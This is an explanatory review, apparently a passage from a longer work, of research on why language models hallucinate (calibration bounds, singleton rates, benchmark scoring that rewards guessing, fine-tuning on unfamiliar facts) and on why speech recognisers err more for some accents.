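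The model can also reject a true statement because it gives that statement too low a probability. Suppose the statements it wrongly rejects make up 10% of the corpus. A calibrated model then also puts about 10% of its probability on statements below the threshold. Nearly all of that 10% goes to false statements, because there are few true statements compared with the possible errors, and each true statement below the threshold gets at most $1/|E|$.

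The theorem's lower bound is close to the actual error rate for a model that has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls just below it. The model therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half the test. The theorem doubles that one half to get 1, then subtracts 2/364 because there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". This gives an error rate of at least 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

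### Why a trained model is calibrated

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives its statements match how often they are right. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, which concerns the group of responses to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives this group and the group's share of the corpus. Even the ignorant model in the birthday example has a $\delta$ of zero.

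Pretraining reduces $\delta$. If the group made up 70% of the corpus but got only 60% of the model's probability, raising the probability of everything in it by the same factor would reduce the loss. Training should make such a simple improvement, so the base model should have little of this error left by the end. This fits OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so.

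The model that always answers "I don't know" is badly miscalibrated, because it puts all its probability on a response that appears only occasionally in the corpus. Its $\delta$ is so large that making no errors is consistent with the theorem. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since only a calibrated base model has to produce them.

### The bound for arbitrary facts

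Nobody knows in advance how many items a model will misjudge, so the general inequality gives no number. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues replace the misjudgment rate with something that one can count, at least in principle:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $c$ is a question, $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to it, and $\min_c |E_c|$ is the size of the smallest such set. $N$ is the number of training examples, $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and $\delta$ is miscalibration as before. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

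The remaining symbol, sr, is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. In a training set of ten statements about birthdays, five might give Einstein's, three a footballer's, and the other two the birthdays of two people who each appear once. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once.

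The bound counts errors on facts that the model never saw, not errors on singletons. Singletons only help to estimate how many unseen facts there are, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, a corpus full of one-off facts must be missing many others of the same kind. The model has no evidence about the missing facts, so the proof can treat their answers as if they were drawn at random after training ended.

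With a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates, the bound depends heavily on the size of the corpus.

| Birthday examples ($N$) | Singleton rate | Term for wrong dates | Term for sample size | Bound before subtracting $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 1 million | 20% | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the bound falls below zero and rules out no error rate, because the proof must allow for more chance variation in a smaller sample. This doesn't imply that models trained on less data make fewer errors.

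Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the singleton rate. They describe an algorithm that memorises every answer in the training data, so it gets every singleton right, and picks at random when it hasn't seen an answer. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

The same algorithm shows why adding "I don't know" to the corpus wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the corpus's writers declined to answer 30% of the time. On questions it has never seen, a calibrated model would also decline 30% of the time, and nearly all of its answers to the other 70% would be wrong. It has learned how often the writers didn't know the answer, which has little to do with which questions the model would get wrong.

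### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that all the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues expect real corpora to produce more errors than the bound requires, and they list "garbage in, garbage out" among the additional causes. They don't treat it formally because they consider it obvious that a model can copy false statements. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that Whisper learned its sign-offs from subtitles.

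Another assumption is that every candidate answer to a question is equally likely to be right, and that the answer to one question gives no clue to the answer to another. Birthdays come close to meeting this assumption, but a person's name is often a good hint to their nationality. For facts like nationality, the singleton rate may overstate how often a model has to be wrong.

The bound also assumes that people ask about topics in the same proportions as the corpus covers them, which they don't. A model tested mostly on Einstein would have an error rate well below the bound, while questions mostly about local councillors could push it far above 20%.

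Finally, the proof assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. On the web, an obituary, a database and a fan page can word the same birthday differently, so counting singletons requires recognising when different wordings state the same fact. The 20% in the birthday example is an illustration, not a measurement of any corpus.

Kalai and colleagues also identify sources of error unrelated to missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The information was in the question, but the model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spells the word out before answering and gets it right. Kalai and colleagues call this kind of cause a "poor model", meaning a model that can't represent the task well or hasn't learned to.

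### Experiments with known facts

Testing the theory requires knowing exactly which facts a model has seen, so Miao and Kearns (2025) built the training data themselves in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They used an earlier version of the bound, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which the error rate is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration and some small terms.

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns set the singleton rate by changing how often records repeated. As that rate went from 0 to 100%, the share of invented records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

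Errors rose with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts, with a slope of one half. That slope is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. But someone who knew only the singleton rate would have expected about twice as many errors as the models made. Miao and Kearns found that the relationship also varied with the model and the data, and they treat it as qualitative.

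Miao and Kearns then tried to exploit the miscalibration term. If a model can make fewer errors by being miscalibrated, developers could miscalibrate it on purpose by repeating a few training examples, which makes the model overconfident about them. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four language models on invented biographies. In one run with T5-Small, 27.65% of the facts were singletons, and they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

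| Model (Miao and Kearns) | Examples repeated early | Examples repeated late |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, T5-Large | Little change | Fewer hallucinations |
| GPT2-Medium, GPT2-Large | 8–10% fewer hallucinations | More hallucinations |

Repeating examples both early and late helped none of the models. The GPT-2 models have the same basic design as most chatbots, so their modest gain is the more relevant one, and copying the T5 recipe might make a chatbot worse.

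Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the models wrote freely, rather than in answers to questions. A model that has become overconfident about some biographies will write those more often, so its share of false output can fall even if it has learned no new facts. Once the repetition began, the model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while the model trained without repetition kept improving. Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained with repetition may produce the repeated facts too often. The paper's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem it tests.

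An older experiment tested how well models remember facts they saw in training. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on a database of three-part facts, such as an album, the relation "has track" and the name of a song. The training text contained nothing else, so they could check every answer against it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched nothing in the database for that question.

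Every model had an error rate of at least 50% on facts that Hron and colleagues had held back from training. The theorem predicts this kind of error, since nobody can work out most track names from other track names. But the largest and longest-trained model also got about 5% of the facts in its own training data wrong, even when that data was only 1% of the database. Always taking the most probable answer cut this to about 1.5%, but left out many correct answers to questions that had several.

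The theorem doesn't explain errors on facts the model saw, because a perfect memoriser wouldn't make them. These errors come from the limits of real training. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data, and the models needed 20 or more passes to approach their lowest error rate. OLMo 2's training, by comparison, made about one and a half passes through its corpus, though ordinary text repeats common facts in different words. More passes eventually made the models worse on the facts they hadn't seen. At a fixed model size, adding facts also raised the error rate.

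These were small models, with at most 1.61 billion parameters, and the exact percentages probably don't carry over to current ones. But the models hallucinated even though every statement in their training data matched the database by design, and the general finding that true text alone doesn't prevent hallucination does carry over.

### Wrong answers from models that know the facts

Missing facts don't explain all the errors of recent models. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of very similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists and a fact that ruled out one of them, and the model had to choose between them. They also asked the model about that fact directly, once for each scientist.

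When the models were given only the names, their error rates ranged from 2.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.23% for DeepSeek V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode. Many of these errors came from models that had answered both direct questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low-thinking setting, answered both correctly for 76% of the pairs but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. Those mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. For every model, cases where it got both direct questions wrong accounted for at most 5.5% of its errors.

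When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%. So the models could compare two profiles, but they often failed to recall the relevant fact and use it at the right moment.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to models following the association that was most frequent in pretraining, even when the question rules it out. In their clearest example, which needs no outside knowledge, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, but many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%.

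The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. Hu and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they couldn't measure how frequent any association was. They tested a simple version, in which models just pick the more famous scientist, but every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Any habit behind the errors must be more specific than a preference for well-known names. Gemini also helped write the scientist questions, so its low error rate is hard to compare with the other models' rates.

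These results support the claim that a model can fail for reasons other than false or missing documents. But they also show that the singleton rate gives no information about a large class of errors, which fall under what Kalai and colleagues call poor models.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers can use post-training to teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, which should remove many of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has no idea of someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and none if it abstains. Guessing never lowers a model's expected score on these tests, however unsure the model is.

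"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank an honest "I don't know" below an answer with some invented details. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores. The paper therefore argues that a separate hallucination test can't do much while the prominent benchmarks all favor guessing over admitting uncertainty.

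Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect on rankings. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but it answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% sure. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the target. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

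$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a target of 75% a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure can then expect to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on four models with the SimpleQA questions. They compared scores with and without a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. In the table, an arrow runs from the plain model to the model with the method.

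| Model (Kalai and colleagues) | Accuracy, scoring rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Errors cost 1 point, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Adopting the method lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy but raises every score when the rule is stated. The middle column is not quite a fair comparison, because the method changed when the instructions told the model always to guess. Instead of abstaining when the two answers disagreed, it picked the better one.

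Penalizing wrong answers seems to matter more than telling the models about the penalty. When wrong answers lost a point but nobody told the models, the method still raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty also didn't make the models careful enough. When the instructions included a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

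### Teaching new facts after pretraining

Post-training can also add errors directly, even when it uses only true statements. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions with correct answers about people, places and works. They first sorted the facts by how reliably the base model could already produce them. A fact counted as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts across ten different prompts. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data while keeping the number of examples the same, and tested the model on other facts.

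The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown, and its test accuracy was at its best. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. With further training, the model learned the unknown facts and its accuracy fell.

| Fine-tuned only on facts the base model (Gekhman and colleagues) | Accuracy on all test questions, stopped early → after 50 passes | Accuracy on questions it always answered correctly before |
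|---|---|---|
| Always got right | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Sometimes got right | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Never got right | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

The last row shows that after learning a set of true but unfamiliar facts, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before.

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to results from all stages of training:

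$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The line predicts an accuracy of about 44% for a model that has learned a training set of only known facts, and about 29% for one that has learned a set of only unknown facts. It accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning data, the effects were in the same direction but less than half as large.

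Why this happens is less clear. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations from later work. In the first, a model faced with an unfamiliar question imitates how its fine-tuning examples answered unfamiliar questions, which in this experiment meant giving a specific name or place. In the second, the newly learned answers become more probable everywhere, even where they are irrelevant. If imitation is the cause, pairing unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" should help. Stopping training early should help in either case.

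The experiment used one model and short questions, and it counted every wrong answer as a sign of hallucination. Still, developers can apply its findings by stopping fine-tuning early or leaving out facts that the base model doesn't know.

### Objections and replies

One difficulty for the theory is that models often invent references to books and articles. People mention a publication in many places, such as journal websites, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues accept this in the 2026 paper and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is probably true and is consistent with a lower bound, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because errors above the minimum can always be blamed on a poor model. A calibrated base model that made clearly fewer errors than the bound allows, on facts without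 a pattern, would count against the theory.

Kalai and colleagues argue that search reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. A model that can look up a birthday needn't remember it, but search sometimes finds nothing, and under ordinary grading the model then does best by guessing. Search also doesn't help with counting letters.

The argument about grading has a larger gap. Kalai and colleagues show that common tests reward guessing and that a different score would favour a more cautious method, but they don't show that these tests made current models guess as much as they do. Showing that would require training two otherwise identical models, one selected by accuracy and one by a score that penalises wrong answers. GPT-5-mini also fits poorly with a strong version of the claim. OpenAI released it although it abstains often and scores slightly lower on accuracy than o4-mini, so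 developers can evidently resist the incentive to build models that guess.

The 2026 paper concedes that stated confidence targets also have a practical weakness, since users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to be careful whenever a prompt mentions penalties but still guess in ordinary conversation.

This view partly overlaps with the view that models invent what the corpus rarely mentions. Both predict more errors on obscure subjects, and the finding by Smith and colleagues that models recall references better on well-covered topics is consistent with both. They differ on which facts models get wrong. If rarity is the cause, the fact was in the corpus but appeared too rarely for the model to remember it, so a larger model or more repetition should help. The theorem is about facts that were never in the corpus, where neither remedy helps. Hron and colleagues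 found both kinds of error in the same models.

When a model's corpus is open, researchers can begin to separate the two by searching it for the fact the model got wrong. If the correct answer is there, the model had a chance to learn it, and the theorem about missing facts can't explain the error.

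## Are speech recognition gaps between accents caused by missing recordings?

Speech recognition models make more mistakes with some accents than with others, and researchers usually attribute this to missing recordings. Liang and Wassink (2026), for example, write in *This Wasn't Made for Me* that the gaps come mainly from imbalances in the training data. They surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented US dialects, who described over-pronouncing words and switching dialect to make these systems work.

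The model's design could also cause the gap, either alone or together with missing recordings. A recogniser that compresses sound heavily might lose details that matter for some accents, and one that relies on its language prior might invent words when the speech is unfamiliar. If recordings are missing, developers should collect more. If the design is the cause, a different model trained on the same recordings would have a smaller gap.

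### Five commercial systems in 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 clips from each group, matched on speaker age, gender and clip length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The error rate was above 50%, which makes a transcript close to useless, for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and only 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

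Recognisers of that time generally had a language model, which predicts words, and a separate acoustic model, which links sounds to words. To find out which part caused the gap, the researchers first checked vocabulary. The systems' vocabularies included 98 to 99% of the words both groups used. The researchers couldn't examine the commercial language models, so they tested three public ones, which predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better than the white speakers'. They then compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had both said, such as "and my mother was a". The error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high. Microsoft's system, the best of the five, got 13% of Black speakers' words wrong, against 7% for white speakers.

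When two groups of speakers say identical phrases, any gap in their error rates must come from the audio. Errors also rose with the number of features of African American English in a clip. Black interviewees in Rochester, New York, used few of these features, and their median error rate of 20% was close to the 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites where the white speakers lived.

The paper gives a shortage of training audio from Black speakers as the "likely cause". That is a reasonable guess, but the study couldn't test it because it had no systems trained on different amounts of that audio to compare. The recordings of Black and white speakers also differed in other ways. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern US, and the interviews with the highest error rates, from Princeville, North Carolina, were on cassette tapes from 2004.

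### Nine models with different designs

Many newer recognisers pass the sound to a language model pretrained on text. That text is mostly standard written English, so the model might replace unfamiliar speech with more standard wording. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine models for this effect. One, Wav2Vec2, converts sound to letters with no language model. Three are versions of Whisper in different sizes, whose decoders learned from transcripts which word sequences are likely. The other five, from the Qwen3, Canary and Granite families, contain a pretrained language model.

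The test used about 43,000 recordings. Some 26,470 came from Fair-Speech, in which people in the US read the same prompts aloud and gave their ethnicity. Another 16,400 or so came from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers reading sentences, and many of these carry an accent label. To measure unevenness, Ginjala and colleagues divided the error rate of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group:

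$$\text{worst-to-best ratio} = \frac{\max_g \text{WER}_g}{\min_g \text{WER}_g}$$

Here $\text{WER}_g$ is the word error rate of group $g$, and each group has at least 50 recordings. A ratio of 1 means the model performs equally well for all groups.

| Model (Ginjala and colleagues) | Error rate, Black speakers | Error rate, white speakers | Ratio across 7 ethnic groups | Ratio across 6 accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
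| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Whisper-small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 4.04 | 3.23 |
| Whisper-medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 3.28 | 3.15 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 3.13 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 3.68 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.03 | 1.82 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 3.47 | 2.00 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 2.53 | 3.30 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.28 | 3.74 |

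Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven groups in all nine models. The difference from white speakers was statistically clear in every model except Whisper-large-v3. Everyone read the same prompts, so this gap too is in how the models handle sound. It appears in three very different model designs, so no single design can be its whole cause. Missing recordings would explain it, but so would anything else these models have in common.

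### What the worst-to-best ratio hides

By the ratio, Wav2Vec2 is the fairest model in the table for ethnicity, although it gets 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong. Compare it with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The difference between Black and white speakers falls from 15.3 percentage points to 5.7, while the ratio nearly doubles, from 1.58 to 3.03. Black speakers get about 80% fewer errors from the newer model, but white speakers get 89% fewer, and the ratio rises because its denominator has become so small. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as a relative measure. (They call Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's relative gap of 203% the highest, but their own results include one of 304%, for Whisper-small.)

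Damaging the audio can even improve the ratio. When the researchers silenced 30% of each Fair-Speech recording, the ratio across ethnic groups fell for every model, because all groups now had high error rates.

The ratio also depends on which group a model transcribes best, and that group varies between models. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that pretrained language models don't widen racial gaps, since the newer models' ratios are no worse overall than Whisper's. But Whisper transcribed Asian speakers best, with an error rate of 3.3% in large-v3. Comparing Black speakers with white speakers instead gives ratios of 1.1 to 1.8 for the three Whisper models and 1.3 to 3.7 for the five newer ones. The newer models look less even on this comparison, mostly because they transcribe white speakers much better than Whisper does.

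Missing recordings don't easily explain Whisper's results for white speakers. Large-v3 makes nearly three times as many errors for white Americans as for Asian Americans reading the same prompts, and it seems very unlikely that its corpus contains less speech by white Americans than by Asian Americans. The cause might be microphones, background noise or reading style, and any of these could also contribute to other gaps in the table.

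### Compression and the size of the language model

Part of a speech recogniser converts the recording into a series of vectors for the language model to use. Qwen3-ASR keeps this series fairly detailed, Canary-Qwen shortens it more, and Granite-Speech compresses it most, using a small network called a Q-former. Among these three models, which each have roughly 2 billion parameters, the accent ratio rises with compression, from 1.82 for Qwen3-ASR to 2.00 for Canary-Qwen and 3.30 for Granite-Speech.

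The larger Qwen3 model has a lower accent ratio than the smaller one, but the larger Granite model has a higher ratio than the smaller one. Ginjala and colleagues therefore conclude that compression predicts accent gaps better than the size of the language model does, perhaps because compression removes fine details of pronunciation and rhythm. For ethnicity, the effect is reversed, and the 2B Granite model has a lower ratio than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

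This is weak evidence that model design affects the gap. It rests on three models from three companies that trained them on different recordings, and the paper lists training data as a confound. The pattern also depends on small groups. Granite-Speech-2B's ratio is high because the denominator is its 3.1% error rate on only 99 Canadian recordings. There are more recordings of Indian accents (511) and American accents (1,193). Dividing the Indian error rate by the American one gives 1.24 for Granite, 1.23 for Canary and 1.35 for Qwen3, so the most compressed model no longer stands out.

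### Words nobody said

Model design has a clearer effect on insertions, which are words in a transcript that were not in the audio. On the Indian-accented recordings, the insertion rate first fell and then jumped with larger Whisper models.

| Indian-accented speech (Ginjala and colleagues) | Word error rate | Wrong words | Added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 17.6% | 12.92% | 3.22% |
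| Whisper-medium | 13.2% | 9.99% | 1.53% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 19.0% | 8.32% | 9.62% |

Large-v3 got fewer spoken words wrong than the smaller models but added so many extra words that its total error rate was the highest of the three. It transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", and another transcript repeated "the 1st day of" over and over. All five newer models had error rates below 3.1% on the same recordings.

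A few recordings probably account for most of what Ginjala and colleagues describe as hallucination specific to Indian accents. Large-v3 added 495 words in total and could write up to 440 tokens per recording, so one or two runaway transcripts could account for a large part of them. The confidence interval for its error rate on Indian accents runs from 9.5% to 43.5%. The researchers computed the interval by repeatedly drawing recordings at random, and its width suggests that the error rate depended on how often they drew a few extreme recordings. Large-v3 also had different training data from the two smaller models, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

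Adding silence inside a recording had similarly erratic effects. Whisper is known to transcribe silence as sign-offs and to invent text for speakers with aphasia, who pause a lot. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to 25% of each recording's length, Whisper-small's accent ratio rose from 3.23 to 15.0, mainly because its errors rose fourfold for African accents, a group of only 51 recordings. When they inserted 50% or 75%, the ratio returned nearly to its original level.

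In large-v3, 75% silence lowered the error rate for Indian accents from 19.2% to 14.5% but raised it for accents from England from 7.7% to 30.4%. A lack of recordings of accents from England can't explain that increase, since the model did well on the same speakers without the silence. More likely, silence triggers invented text somewhat unpredictably, which makes the model seem worse at whichever accents are affected.

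The kind of error varies with model design. When the researchers silenced 30% of each Fair-Speech recording, Whisper-small added 51,797 words, 86% of them repetitions, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B added 1,353, only 3% of them repetitions. Wav2Vec2, which has no language model that could fall into a loop, also produced few repetitions. Repetition loops therefore seem to come from the decoder, though the models also differ in their training data.

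### Call centres and the wrong language

Speech read aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation, and the sentences may already be in a model's training data. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* by recording 156 people acting out customer service calls without a script. The collection has 128.6 hours of speech in 14 accents, and none of it was public before the test.

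| Accent (Beck and colleagues) | Average of 12 models | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Whisper-large-v2 | Whisper-large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Canadian | 9.9% | 6.9% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| African American | 10.1% | 7.2% | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| British | 11.7% | 9.2% | 14.2% | 16.6% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% | 33.0% | 11.9% |
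| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% | 15.9% | 18.0% |

Large-v3 does comparatively well on Indian English here, while large-v2 fails. This is another reason to doubt that large-v3 has a general problem with Indian accents.

The ranking of accents only partly fits the missing-recordings explanation. Singaporean and Scottish speech is presumably rare in training data, but so is Australian speech compared with American, and Australians had the lowest error rate. Canadians had an error rate about 40% higher than speakers of general American English, whose accent is very similar. With only 10 to 16 speakers per accent, a few unclear speakers or bad microphones could shift an accent's error rate by several points.

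The way a team cuts up the audio can matter more than the accent. Averaged over all accents, Whisper-large-v3's error rate was 10.7% when people marked where each stretch of speech began and ended, and 42.9% when a program cut the audio every 30 seconds. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a test of British accents for financial voice assistants, found that chunking hurt one model's accuracy on Scottish speech in particular. When run on chunks of audio, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 22.2% for Scottish speech, which gave it the widest spread across accents of any model tested, at 9.4 points.

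Newer models have not reliably narrowed the gaps either. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two sets. On one set, the error rate for English speakers whose first language is Nkore rose by 65 points from one model to the next.

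Metzger and colleagues blame the way developers test. The developers' reports on these models contain 61 evaluations on English datasets, 12 of which took accent diversity into account, so a model could get much worse for some accents without anyone noticing. This explanation is plausible, though the comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast by picking the worst accent in advance. The 65-point rise was also between models from different companies, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS, and MMS's developers mainly wanted to cover more languages.

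An accent can also make a recogniser misidentify the language. Whisper predicts the language first and then transcribes in it, so a wrong prediction ruins the whole transcript. In *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (Feng, Tan and Pilanci, 2026), Whisper-small identified American-accented English as English 96% of the time, Singaporean English 81% and Malaysian English 63%. One Singaporean speaker's request in a hotel scenario came out in Malay or Indonesian.

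Feng and colleagues trained a small language detector on the output of Whisper's encoder, without changing Whisper itself, using 100 recordings for each of ten accents. This raised accuracy on Malaysian English to 99.5%. The encoder's output must therefore have contained enough information to identify the speech as English, and the fault lay in how the rest of the model used it. The comparison is uneven because the new detector only had to choose between English and Chinese, while Whisper's own can choose from nearly a hundred languages. But in a harder test with five languages, the new detector still raised accuracy from 72% to 97%.

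### Adding accented recordings to a fixed model

Developers can test the missing-recordings explanation directly by adding the recordings without changing the model's design. Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, using a 120-million-parameter Google model for short voice queries. Only 5% of the model's original transcribed data came from southern states, and a classifier labelled 2% of that portion as African American English.

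The team used the classifier and rough location data to find about 8.4 million more such queries, had a larger model transcribe them, and fine-tuned the recogniser on the transcribed queries.

| Queries added (Garg and colleagues) | Error rate, mainstream English | Error rate, African American English | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| All | 5.2% | 6.0% | 15.4% |
| From 70 large cities only | 5.4% | 6.3% | 16.7% |
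| From southern states only | 5.5% | 6.1% | 10.9% |

Adding all the queries narrowed the gap from 1.3 points to 0.8 without harming recognition of mainstream speech. On a second test set, from the 70 cities, the gap narrowed much less, from 2.3 points to 2.0, and the relative gap fell from 53.5% to 45.4%. Adding only the southern queries gave the smallest relative gap, but both groups had more errors than with all the queries, so part of the apparent gain in fairness came from making the model worse for mainstream speakers.

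On short phrases found in both kinds of speech, the error rate for African American English fell from 2.1% to 1.8%, so the model did learn something about how the dialect sounds. However, the experiment has no control run with the same number of extra mainstream queries. The classifier also selected the test recordings, and it had detected only 31% of the African American English in the full set of labelled queries, so the tests may have left out many speakers.

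Even a perfect version of this experiment would not show how much of the original gap came from missing recordings, because fine-tuning starts from a model already trained mostly on other speech. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) reports that pretraining on unrelated audio can carry a gap over into the finished recogniser. The same recordings might have closed more of the gap if they had been included in pretraining.

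Speech recognition for an accent can improve without more recordings of that accent. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, fine-tuned copies of one multilingual model on American speakers and tested them on six non-native accents. With five hours of training audio in total, increasing the number of speakers from one to 15 cut the character error rate from 19.8% to 15.6%. When all the audio came from one speaker, using up to 40 hours improved results on American speech but left the error rate on non-native accents at around 20%.

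They also replaced a few of the American speakers with people who had other accents, keeping the number of speakers and hours the same, and found little benefit. But the new accents were Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand, and at most four of the 20 speakers had them, so this is a weak test of whether recordings of Vietnamese-accented English, for example, would help Vietnamese speakers. The result for the number of speakers is more useful, because a corpus can have thousands of hours in an accent but few speakers.

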